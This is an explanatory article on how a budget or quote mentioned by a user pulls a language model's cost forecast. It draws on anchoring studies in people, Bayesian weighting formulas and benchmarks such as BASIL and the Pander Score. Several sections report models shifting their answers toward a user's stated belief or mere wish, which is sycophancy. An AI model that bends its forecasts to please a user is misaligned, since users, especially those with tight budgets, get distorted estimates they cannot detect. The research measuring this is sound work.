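# How a user's budget or quoted estimate shifts a language model's forecast

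## What a budget or a quote does in a request for a forecast

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. People use these models to get forecasts, which are statements about unknown quantities or future events, such as what a renovation will cost or how likely a law is to pass. A forecast can be one number, a range or a probability. People who ask for one often mention a number of their own. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a number people see before making a judgment tends to pull their judgment toward it, even when the number is irrelevant.

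The example throughout is a user who describes a kitchen, asks a model what it will cost to renovate, and adds either "my budget is $20,000" or "a builder quoted $45,000". A budget is the amount the user can or wants to spend, and a quoted estimate is a figure the user passes on from someone else. The kitchen is the same in both cases, but whether the forecast should be the same depends on the number's role in the request.

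### Limit, evidence or noise

A number in the request can set a limit on the plan. If a user has $20,000 to spend on a renovation, a helpful answer changes the renovation to fit, for example by keeping the old cabinets and leaving the sink where it is. The budget does not change the price of the renovation the user originally described. A number can also be evidence about the cost. A builder who quotes $45,000 after seeing the kitchen may have noticed old wiring that the user never mentioned, so the quote may contain information that the description lacks. Or the number can have no bearing on the cost, like a figure the user half remembers from a television program about someone else's house.

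The wording alone often leaves it unclear which of these the user means. "My budget is $20,000" normally states a limit, but a user who chose that figure after asking friends what their kitchens cost is also giving evidence about the price, while a user who chose it by looking at a savings account is not. A quote can be ambiguous too. The builder may have priced the job high because he did not want it, or may have priced a bigger job than the one the user describes to the model. The user may also be mentioning the quote mainly in the hope of hearing that it is too high.

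Professionals also confuse these meanings. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, argue that imprecise use of words such as "estimate" contributes to the software industry's frequent cost overruns. Aranda (2005), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, collected several meanings of "estimate": the least effort a job could possibly take, the average effort, a safe figure that will probably not be exceeded, and the budget itself. In another usage, the hours are fixed and the estimator works out how much can be built in them. The distinction matters in practice because a household that adopts a forecast as its budget has an even chance of overspending if the forecast is as likely to be too low as too high.

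The way a question is framed also changes people's estimates. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked some software professionals how much effort a piece of work required, and asked others how much of it they could complete in a stated number of hours. The group given the hours made much lower effort estimates for the same work. After two further studies, the researchers classed this as a form of anchoring. Something similar happens when a user asks whether $20,000 will be enough, because a figure that should only limit the plan also influences the estimate of what the plan costs.

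### How to measure the shift

To see what a number did to an answer, one needs to know what the answer would have been without it. The baseline forecast is the forecast the model gives when the request leaves the user's number out. An anchor is any number, seen before or during a judgment, that may pull the answer toward itself. The pull is the share of the distance from the baseline forecast to the user's number that the answer moves:

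pull = (answer − baseline forecast) ÷ (user's number − baseline forecast)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's baseline forecast for the kitchen is $32,000, and that it drops to $26,000 when the user adds the $20,000 budget. The forecast has moved $6,000 of the $12,000 between the baseline and the budget, so the pull is 0.5. The pull would be 0 if the budget had no effect and 1 if the forecast matched it. If the user instead adds the builder's $45,000 quote and the forecast rises to $38,500, the pull is again 0.5, because the forecast has moved $6,500 of the $13,000 between the baseline and the quote.

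Many experimenters use a related measure, the anchoring index, which needs no baseline. They show some people a high anchor and others a low one, and divide the difference between the two groups' answers by the difference between the anchors. For the invented kitchen, the index is $12,500 divided by $25,000, or 0.5. Because the index averages the anchors' upward and downward effects, it can hide a large difference between those effects.

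A pull of 0.5 toward a careful builder's quote may be exactly right, while the same pull toward a bank balance is a mistake, so neither measure is a measure of error. The important quantity is unwarranted influence, meaning movement beyond what the information in the number justifies. It depends on how reliable the number is compared with the model's own knowledge. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the example of a buyer who starts from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjusts for a fourth bedroom, which is a sensible use of an anchor. If the anchor is irrelevant, any trace of it in the answer means the person has adjusted too little.

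Many forecasts also state a confidence level, and calibration measures how closely that confidence matches how often the forecasts prove true. If a well-calibrated model gives 90% ranges for the final bills on a hundred kitchens, about ninety of the bills should fall inside them. An irrelevant number in the request can worsen calibration by shifting the whole range toward that number without widening it.

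### The effect in human judgment

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant. They had rigged it, as Collins notes, to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. Although the number was irrelevant to the question, the median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Dividing the 20-point difference between the medians by the 55-point difference between the wheel numbers gives an anchoring index of about 0.36. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

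The anchor can also come from a person's own partial calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in rising order gave a median of 512. The true answer is 40,320. The researchers proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from the result.

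Valuing a house is closer to the renovation request, because someone chose the number for a purpose. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had students and estate agents tour a house and appraise it, and varied only the listing price they were shown. EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties* reports that agents valued the house at an average of $114,204 when shown the lowest listing price, $119,900, and $128,754 when shown the highest, $149,900. These averages give an index of 0.49. Aranda adds that the listing price influenced inexperienced people more than experienced ones. A later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 0.67 for agents.

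These figures are harder to interpret than those from the wheel. A seller usually has some reason for a listing price, so it is sensible for an agent to give it a little weight. The experimenters had made the price up, but the agents had no way of knowing that. Some of the 0.49 may therefore be a reasonable response to apparent evidence, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

The closest human parallel to a user's budget is in software estimation. *The Impact of Customer Expectation on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg, 2004) studied what happens when estimators learn what a customer expects. According to Aranda, participants had to estimate a short programming task by breaking it into its component activities, and the customer's expectation still affected their totals. Jørgensen's 2008 talk, *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software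 Development Effort Estimation*, gave the wording and results of an experiment of this design. One group of software professionals read that the customer thought 1,000 work-hours was a reasonable estimate for a system, and another group read that the customer thought 50 was reasonable. Both groups also read that the customer knew very little about the effort involved, and that they must not let the customer's expectation influence them. A control group read nothing about the customer's expectation.

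| What the customer was said to expect | Average estimate | Pull from the control group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 555 hours | 0.18 |
| No figure given | 456 hours | (baseline) |
| 50 hours | 99 hours | 0.88 |

The anchoring index here is 0.48, almost the same as for the estate agents, but a single index doesn't show how uneven the effect was. The high figure barely moved the estimates, while the low one pulled them down almost to its own level, which is worrying for anyone with a tight budget. Afterwards, no participant felt the figure had affected them much, and most said it had not affected them at all.

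Seminar exercises differ from paid work because participants have little time, work alone, and in some cases lack experience with the kind of system in question. Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, therefore hired 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects, without telling them that they were in an experiment. They paid each company about $1,500 on average. For one project, about half of the companies received a specification that mentioned a preliminary budget of $10,000, worth roughly 100 hours of work. The specification added that the budget was not based on any knowledge of the real cost and that the client would extend it if necessary. According to Jørgensen's slides, the median estimate was 724 hours with that passage and 956 without it, a pull of about 0.27 toward the 100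 hours.

So experienced firms that were being paid for realism still gave a median estimate about a quarter lower when they were shown a budget, even with an explicit disclaimer. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a talk, Jørgensen described the difference as large and statistically significant, but the published paper uses that description only for a different change to the specifications, an unrealistically short schedule. That schedule lowered the median for another project from 214 hours to 142, although haste should, if anything, add work. The paper concludes that most of the effects were much smaller than in the laboratory. Aranda (2011), in a review of the study, likewise concludes that most of the effects seem to be there but are often too weak to reach statistical significance. Laboratory figures are therefore good evidence that anchoring exists, but they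 don't reliably show how much it will distort a real estimate.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, gives a typical anchoring index of 0.3 to 0.6 in studies of people. In her own trial with language models, the index ranged from below zero to above 1, depending on the set-up.

### Anchoring and sycophancy

Either anchoring or sycophancy can explain why a model's forecast moves toward a user's budget. Anchoring is the pull of any number on a forecast, no matter whose number it is. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes or seems to want. A number from a wheel of fortune can cause anchoring but not sycophancy, because it doesn't reflect anyone's beliefs or wishes.

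When a user writes "my budget is $20,000", anchoring and sycophancy could both explain a lower forecast, because the number is low and the user would presumably like the cost to be low. The two explanations predict different results if the user instead writes "a builder quoted $45,000, which seems far too high to me". Anchoring should still pull the forecast up toward $45,000, while sycophancy should push it down toward the user's opinion. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one may not work for the other. For example, telling a model that the user has no preference about the answer might reduce sycophancy, but the number would still be in the request and could still anchor the forecast.

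Researchers face the same puzzle with people. Aranda lists the wish to please as a source of bad judgment, but classes it as a matter of motivation, separate from errors in processing information. The customer-expectation experiments mix the two, since the number comes from a client and estimators are used to keeping clients happy. The field test reduces that motive somewhat, because the companies knew they would not be invited to build the systems, so a low estimate could not win them the contract. It Will Never Work in Theory (2012), a site that reviews software research, describes a later experiment in which Jørgensen and Grimstad studied the question with hundreds of paid developers from several countries. They propose that people who define themselves more through their relations with others search harder for indirect messages, find irrelevant context harder to ignore and care more about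 giving a socially desirable answer. If they are right, the two causes occur together in people, and those who are more alert to what a client wants will also find the client's number harder to ignore.

### What changes when the adviser is a language model

Human advisers are prone to all of this too, so in one sense a model that anchors is no worse than a builder who does. One difference is scale. A household that consults several builders gets several different errors, which may partly cancel out, but a model that tends to move halfway toward whatever number people mention can repeat the same kind of mistake in a great many conversations. The mistake would also affect people unevenly. If two owners of identical kitchens mention different budgets because they have different savings, the one with less money would get the lower forecast, despite being less able to afford an overrun.

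The effect is also hard for the user to notice. Jørgensen could detect the effect of the customer's figure because he had a control group. Someone asking about a kitchen normally sees only one answer and never learns what the model would have forecast without the number. They could find out by asking again in a new conversation and leaving the number out, but nothing in the answer gives them a reason to do so.

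The reasons that come with the answer don't help much either. A model can support $26,000 or $32,000 with an equally tidy list of cabinets, countertops and labor, because the plausible cost of each item covers a wide range. Such ranges can be very wide. For the project with the $10,000 budget, Jørgensen reports estimates from 240 to 3,371 hours among the 46 companies. Every line of a breakdown can therefore be sensible even if the total was shifted considerably by a budget or quote that doesn't appear in it.

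A user who passes on a builder's quote often wants a second opinion, which is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the quote. In the invented example, the model's baseline forecast was $13,000 below the quote, but the gap shrank to $6,500 after the user mentioned it. If the builder knew something about the kitchen that the model did not, the second forecast may be more accurate. But if he simply priced high, the user will think the quote is only a little high, even though the model's baseline forecast was almost a third below it.

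## When a mentioned number should change the forecast

How much a builder's quote should change the forecast depends on how uncertain the baseline forecast is and how far off the builder's quotes usually are.

### The weight of a quote

Let m be the baseline forecast and s its standard deviation, which measures how widely the true cost could differ from it. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the true cost falls within one standard deviation of m about two times in three. Let q be the quote and e the standard deviation of the builder's errors. The proper weight for the quote is

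weight = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

and the new forecast is m + weight × (q − m). The weight is the pull that an ideal answer would show, so one can compare it directly with the pull a model does show.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which is the rule for revising a belief given new evidence. It weights each figure by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. The precisions add, so the combined forecast is less uncertain than either figure alone. Its standard deviation is the square root of s²e² ÷ (s² + e²).

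Take the invented baseline of $32,000 and give it a standard deviation of $6,000. If the builder's quotes have an error of $9,000, his $45,000 gets a weight of 36 ÷ (36 + 81), or 0.31. The forecast should rise by $4,000 to $36,000, and its standard deviation should shrink to about $5,000. A model that ignored the quote would also be making a mistake, because its forecast would stay $4,000 too low. The right answer changes a good deal with the builder's accuracy:

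| Standard deviation of the builder's errors | Weight of his quote | New forecast | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 0.80 | $42,400 | $2,700 |
| $6,000 | 0.50 | $38,500 | $4,200 |
| $9,000 | 0.31 | $36,000 | $5,000 |
| $18,000 | 0.10 | $33,300 | $5,700 |

The formula assumes that the quote is unbiased (the builder's errors average zero), that his errors are independent of the model's, and that both are normally distributed. Renovation costs are skewed, since a job can run to double its expected cost but can't cost less than nothing. Working with the logarithm of the cost removes much of this skew.

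The normal distribution also means that the weight stays the same however far the quote is from the baseline. That is reasonable for the $45,000 quote. With these error sizes, the gap between quote and baseline has a standard deviation of about $10,800, so a gap of $13,000 is unremarkable. A quote of $90,000 would be more than five standard deviations from the baseline. The builder would then most likely have priced a different job, and averaging his figure with the model's would make no sense.

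### A number with no weight

A user who bases a $20,000 budget on their savings would have named the same figure whatever the kitchen cost. A number is uninformative when the user is equally likely to mention it at every possible cost, so this budget has a weight of 0 and the forecast should stay at $32,000.

The model can still use the budget to tell the user how likely the job is to cost $20,000 or less. That figure is two standard deviations below the baseline, so the chance is 2.3%, or about one in 44. But if the budget pulls the forecast 30% of the way from the baseline to $20,000, the forecast becomes $28,400 and the model will tell the user that the chance is 8.1%, or about one in 12. The pull also lowers the 90% range, from between about $22,100 and $41,900 to between $18,500 and $38,300. If the baseline was well calibrated, the shifted range will contain the final bill only 84% of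 the time, and nearly all the misses will be bills above the range.

Unwarranted influence is the pull a model shows minus the weight the number should get. For this budget, it is the full 0.3. For the $45,000 quote, a pull of 0.5 minus a proper weight of 0.31 leaves 0.19, or $2,500 of the $6,500 that the forecast moved. The proper weight depends on the information available when the model answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) point out in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that, on factual questions, good evidence can support a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can be true. Similarly, a model can give a quote too much weight even if the final bill matches it.

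### Budgets that describe the job

A budget that only limits the plan should still change the forecast if the user is asking what they will spend rather than what the job costs. If a user with a $20,000 budget will cut the job to fit it, a forecast of spending close to $20,000 is correct.

A budget can also fill a gap in the description. "A new kitchen" might mean stock cabinets or custom ones, and a $20,000 budget makes stock cabinets more likely, so the model has a legitimate reason to lower its forecast. It no longer has that reason once the user has specified the cabinets, countertop and appliances. If the request doesn't make clear whether the budget should determine what the job includes, the model can forecast $32,000 for the job as described and list cuts that would bring it down to $20,000, or it can ask what the user meant.

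### Quotes that repeat what the model already knows

A builder may have worked out his price from the same published averages that the model learned from. His quote then partly repeats information that is already in the baseline, and the two figures will tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the weight becomes

weight = (s² − ρse) ÷ (s² + e² − 2ρse)

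With a correlation of 0.5, the weight of the $45,000 quote drops from 0.31 to 0.14, and the forecast should rise only to about $33,900. With a correlation of two thirds, the weight is 0, even though the quote is still unbiased and the builder competent.

Several quotes can also be double-counted if their errors are correlated. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a formula by the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, in which k equally accurate figures whose errors have correlation ρ carry as much information as k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Three equally accurate quotes whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 1.5 independent quotes.

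One apparent remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this on 2,976 artificial problems in which two sources each gave three reports on a yes/no question. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the exact answer. Three agreeing reports from one source provided as much evidence as 3 independent reports if their errors were independent, 1.7 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3, and 1 if the reports were copies.

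When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly, and their answers got worse. The added error was about equal to the error of the rule itself, which means that both models had been almost exactly right without it. The instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. Leading models can evidently do this arithmetic when the prompt states how reliable each report is. A user passing on a builder's quote almost never includes that information, so the model has to guess how reliable the quote is.

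A wrong number may mislead a model most when it looks plausible. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's errors more often when those errors match answers they already found plausible. This suggests that a model is more likely to accept a quote that is $5,000 too high than an absurd one.

### Quotes from someone with an interest

A builder might quote high to leave room for bargaining, or low to get the job and charge for extras later. A bias of known direction and size is easy to correct. If similar builders quote $5,000 above the final cost on average, the model should treat $45,000 as $40,000, and the forecast rises to about $34,500. An unknown bias adds to e, which reduces the weight.

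Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from an adviser with a known bias. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's "cheap talk" model, in which the adviser loses nothing by sending any message and can't commit in advance to being truthful. The adviser knows a value between 0 and 1 and wants the listener to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount, the bias. Since the listener knows this and would discount any exact figure, the adviser can credibly convey only a range that contains the value. A bias of 0.01 allows the scale to be divided into up to seven ranges, while a bias of 0.12 allows only two, so the listener learns only whether the value is above or below 0.26.

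Some quotes are binding. A builder who signs a fixed-price contract has to do the work for that amount, so his figure largely settles what the user would pay him, though not what another builder would charge. People seem to adjust for incentives quite well. *Under the Influence* (2026) reviews studies in which people trust scientific research less after learning that it was privately funded, and recent work in which an ideal Bayesian model best describes how people discount advice from someone who stands to gain from it.

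### BASIL: checking a model against its own probabilities

To apply the standard to a real model, researchers need to know how uncertain the model is and how informative it takes the evidence to be. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask the model for both. In one of their tasks, a model reads part of a conversation, such as a negotiation, and forecasts how it will end. It gives the probability of an outcome X without any further evidence, the probability of some evidence E if X happens and if X does not, and finally the probability of X given E. Bayes' rule determines what the last figure should have been:

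P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)]

Suppose a model puts the chance of a deal at 40%, and rates the evidence 60% likely if the deal goes through and 30% likely if it doesn't. Its updated forecast should then be 57%. An answer of 75% would be a Bayesian error of 18 points, whether or not the deal happens. The test compares the model's answers only with each other, so it also works where there is no agreed truth. The researchers also used it on judgments of morality and social acceptability.

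The researchers asked for the final probability in three ways. The first version gave only the evidence. The second said that a named person believed X would happen because of the evidence, and the third replaced the name with "I". A stranger's opinion is weak evidence and may reasonably move the answer a little. If the answer moves more when the same opinion is the user's, that is a sign of sycophancy. The researchers measured movement in log odds, the logarithm of the probability that X happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Starting from 50%, a rise of 0.62 leads to 65% and a rise of 0.07 to 52%.

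| Model | Change from no opinion to a named person's | Further change when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models moved further when an opinion was the user's than when it was a stranger's. Each difference was statistically significant, but the sizes varied widely. In the two small Llama models, essentially all of the movement depended on the opinion being the user's, while GPT-4o mini moved about four fifths as far for a stranger's opinion as for the user's. These models are small or older, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

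The comparison between stranger and user is cleaner because only the name changes. Between the first two versions, the status of the evidence also changes, from something the model should take as known to a reason that somebody gives. Even the cleaner comparison doesn't prove that the extra movement in the forecast is unwarranted, because a user who shares a negotiation may have taken part in it, just as an owner has seen a kitchen that a stranger has not.

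Most of the models' Bayesian error came from how they handled evidence in general. Without any opinion in the prompt, the typical error (root mean square) ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion changed it by between −0.03 and 0.06.

The user's opinion raised the error when the model had already moved further than Bayes' rule allows, and usually lowered it when the model had not moved far enough. Raising an estimate that is already too high necessarily makes it less accurate. But a model that gives a careful builder's quote too little weight may move closer to $36,000 because the user seems to believe the quote, and a test that measures only accuracy would count this as an improvement.

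Atwell and colleagues also tried three remedies. One corrects the model's initial probabilities using cases with known outcomes, then adjusts the later probabilities to match. This reduced Bayesian error, while correcting the initial probabilities alone increased it. The other two retrain the model. BayesSFT trains it on 600 of its own most consistent answers, and BayesDPO shows it pairs of answers and rewards the more consistent one. Both reduced Bayesian error in Llama 3.2 1B.

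The effect on sycophancy was less clear. BayesSFT cut the extra movement toward the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but movement toward a named stranger rose from about zero to 0.66. When the researchers averaged five answers per question instead of taking one, BayesSFT increased the total movement from 0.51 to 0.77. BayesDPO reduced the total whether they took one answer or averaged five. Someone asking a model about a kitchen can't use these remedies, which require past outcomes or access to the model's training.

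### Does the pull grow with the source's reliability?

BASIL varies who holds the opinion, but the weighting formula depends on the source's accuracy. Shapira and colleagues tested whether models respond to that accuracy in October 2026, using GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. They attributed the sentence to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook, several sources in agreement, or a lookup tool. In a separate test, they described the source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

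The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. Sources that sounded credible moved them far more often than the user did. When the user and a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source that appeared more trustworthy. The formula would predict all of this. But the user moved models more often than an acquaintance with no credentials did, which agrees with BASIL.

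A model can have good reason to follow a wrong answer in this test. On a question with ten options, if a source's errors are spread evenly across the wrong ones, its endorsement should multiply the odds of the option it names by about 2 when the source is 20% accurate, 9 at 50% and 81 at 90%. A model that considered its own answer 18 times as likely as the endorsed one should therefore keep its answer if the source is 50% accurate and switch if the source is 90% accurate. The result from Shapira and colleagues establishes the right direction for the movement but leaves open how large it should be.

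Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, do estimate an amount, for financial advice. They used a survey that asked the same American households twice, two years apart, how much investment risk they were willing to take. Although 41% changed their answer, the average barely moved, which suggests that much of the change was noise. They estimate that age, income, wealth and education predict 21% of the variation in answers, lasting attitudes account for a further 26%, and the remaining 53% is noise. Substituting 26% for s² and 53% for e² in the weighting formula gives the stated answer a weight of 0.33.

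The researchers gave seven current models the profiles of 800 households and changed only the risk answer. This moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. To test whether the models were discounting the answer, the researchers added a note in another run saying that such answers are very reliable. Without the note, five models responded at least 96% as strongly as with it, and the two Claude models responded 77% and 89% as strongly. If the response with the note is each model's undiscounted response, the advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have. That assumption is hard to check, and the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews used to measure reliability, so some people had probably changed their minds. Using the higher reliability from a six-month retest with no crisis in between, the advice still moved 1.8 to 2.4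 times as far as it should have.

Telling the models that the answer was unreliable made most of their recommendations shift less, but it also raised the recommended share of stocks for people unwilling to take any risk from 4% to 22%. Asking a clarifying question worked better. In a scripted test, the average swing after a mistaken answer fell from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the adviser asked about the change and the client corrected it, and the models still responded fully when the client said the change was deliberate. The scripted replies were unambiguous, which real ones often aren't. Still, the result is encouraging for the budget problem, because the main fact the model lacks is whether $20,000 is a limit or a guess at the price.

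### Ordinary updating or something more

Shapira and colleagues argue that when a model agrees with a user's false claim, the cause is mostly an error in ordinary updating, in which the model gives the claim more weight than its evidence justifies. They told models in one condition that the user would see the answer, and in another that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions, and separate checks confirmed that the models had registered who would see the answer. This counts against the idea that models adjust their answers to suit their audience. Training on people's approval could still have created the habit, since the habit could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

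They also found that models more willing to follow a user are also more willing to follow a good source. On questions where the suggestion was correct half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected many corrections it should have accepted. Prompts that discourage sycophancy lowered both rates.

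Yielding to users and responding to reliable sources depend partly on the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When researchers zeroed 1,000 parameters that contributed to agreeing with users in Llama 3.1 8B, the model yielded to the user on 37.5% of new questions instead of 57.4%, but correct claims from reliable sources also moved it less than half as far as before. A separate search for the parameters behind responses to reliable sources found many of the same ones, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

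Some of their own results, however, are hard to explain as updating. In one test, the user expressed only a wish that a certain answer was right. A wish is not evidence about a question of fact, so it should get a weight of 0, like the savings-account budget. Llama still switched to the wished-for answer on 58% of the questions, about as often as when the user claimed to believe it. Qwen did so on 74%, compared with 51% for a stated belief. Both are small models, and the test did not include the four leading models.

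Other experiments also find shifts that the evidence doesn't support. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's change in confidence after advice with that of an ideal Bayesian observer. Advice that agreed with the model's first choice moved its confidence 1.1 times as far as the ideal observer's, and advice that disagreed moved it 2.6 times as far. If the same holds for prices, the model will give too much weight to a quote far from the baseline, even when the user has no stake in it.

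*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with follow-up challenges, in which a simulated user disputes the model's answer and offers another. Each model was challenged both when the user was right and when the user was wrong. Only the two GPT-6 models were good at yielding more readily when the user was right. When the user cited a source that the model couldn't look up, five of the seven models yielded more readily, and four became worse at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones.

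The Pander Score is the most direct measure of unwarranted influence on current models. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, built it from 349 factual claims and more than 11,000 prompts that differ in how strongly the user seems to believe the claim. They removed any prompts that contained new evidence, so the user's attitude should get a weight close to 0. A score of 20 means that the belief expressed in the answer moves, on average, a fifth as far as the user's, much like a pull of 0.2.

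In ordinary conversation, the leading models in August 2026 scored between 1 (Claude Fable 5, indistinguishable from zero) and 28 (GLM-5.2), with GPT-5.6 Sol at 7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 16. A low score alone doesn't show good judgment, because a model that ignored all evidence would also score low. But the spread shows that this kind of influence is avoidable.

Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task instead of asking a question, even though the researchers kept only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's to 65. The prompts were about factual claims, not prices, but "write a plan for my $20,000 kitchen renovation" is also a task with a built-in assumption. A user who makes that request may be less likely to learn that the job costs $32,000 than one who asks for the price.

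## Experiments with numbers that carry no information

A forecast should not move toward a figure from a random-number generator, so experimenters can treat any such movement as unwarranted influence and measure it directly. With a builder's quote, they would first have to work out how much movement was reasonable.

### The standard design

Experimenters ask a model the same question with no anchor, with a high anchor and with a low one, each time in a new conversation. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, many experimenters repeat every version and calculate the anchoring index from the median answers.

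One published question asks how much water the world's commercial avocado farms use in a year. The true figure is 6.9 billion cubic meters, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85. Suppose, with invented answers, that a model's median is 5.5 after the low anchor and 8.5 after the high one:

anchoring index = (8.5 − 5.5) ÷ (10.85 − 3.65) = 3 ÷ 7.2 = 0.42

The version with no anchor separates the two effects. If its median is 6, the high anchor has a pull of 0.52 and the low one a pull of 0.21.

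### SynAnchors

The avocado question comes from SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions that Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) used to test eleven models in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated candidate questions from human-written examples. Annotators then looked up the true values and discarded questions that had probably appeared in a model's training data. They wanted models to have to estimate, so they preferred asking how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter, for example, to asking how tall it is.

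In 60 of the questions, the model first answers whether the quantity is higher or lower than the anchor, which lies between half and twice the true value, and then estimates the quantity. In the other 40, an unrelated number comes before the question. For example, one prompt mentions 939 socks in a drawer before the question of how many billion trees grow in the Amazon rainforest (about 390).

The researchers sent most versions to each model 100 times. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the answers after the high and low anchors differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. A question with an unrelated number counted as anchored if the answers with and without the number differed significantly and by more than 20% on average.

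| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Huang and colleagues put the usual human index at 0.4 to 0.6. Six of the eleven models scored within or above that range, while most of the larger models scored below it. The smallest models often failed to give a usable number, and the published percentages imply that the index for Qwen 2.5 0.5B rests on only two questions. All eleven models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the gap between the two kinds of anchor.

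A plausible explanation for that gap is that the anchor can be informative. Someone who asks whether a quantity is higher or lower than 10.85 has normally chosen 10.85 for a reason, and in SynAnchors the anchor was always within a factor of two of the truth. A model that doesn't know the answer could sensibly treat the anchor as a hint, as the estate agents could with a listing price. The number of socks in a drawer carries no information about the answer, so a model has no good reason to respond to it.

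The scoring may also exaggerate the pull. The researchers ignored the sign of each question's index, so a shift away from the anchor raised the average as much as a shift toward it. For unrelated numbers, they measured the average change between paired answers in either direction. Some of that change would appear even if both prompts were identical, because the model's answers vary. The results show that unrelated numbers change answers, but they are a poor measure of how far answers move toward those numbers. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) instead examined the probabilities that six open-source models assign to possible answers. The effects were mostly toward the anchor, but their size varied widely between models.

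Huang and colleagues also looked for the effect inside Llama 3.1 8B, which processes text in 32 successive layers. They took ten questions on which the model had been anchored and added noise to certain words, including the anchor and the subject of the question. Then they restored the original internal state for one word at one layer at a time and measured how far the model's probabilities for its answer returned to normal. Restoring the anchor, or the words "higher" and "lower", helped in the early layers but hardly at all after the middle. The anchor mattered no more than the subject of the question. The researchers therefore call the effect shallow. But a model passes information from one word to later words as it works, so the anchor's influence may have moved to later words by the middle layers instead of fading.

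The two reasoning models had the lowest overall anchoring rates, 22% and 25%, possibly because further reasoning might dilute anchoring if it is shallow. The anchor also appeared less often in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on questions where the model was not anchored. But both reasoning models are also very large, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of size. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found no model family in its panel whose reasoning version was less biased.

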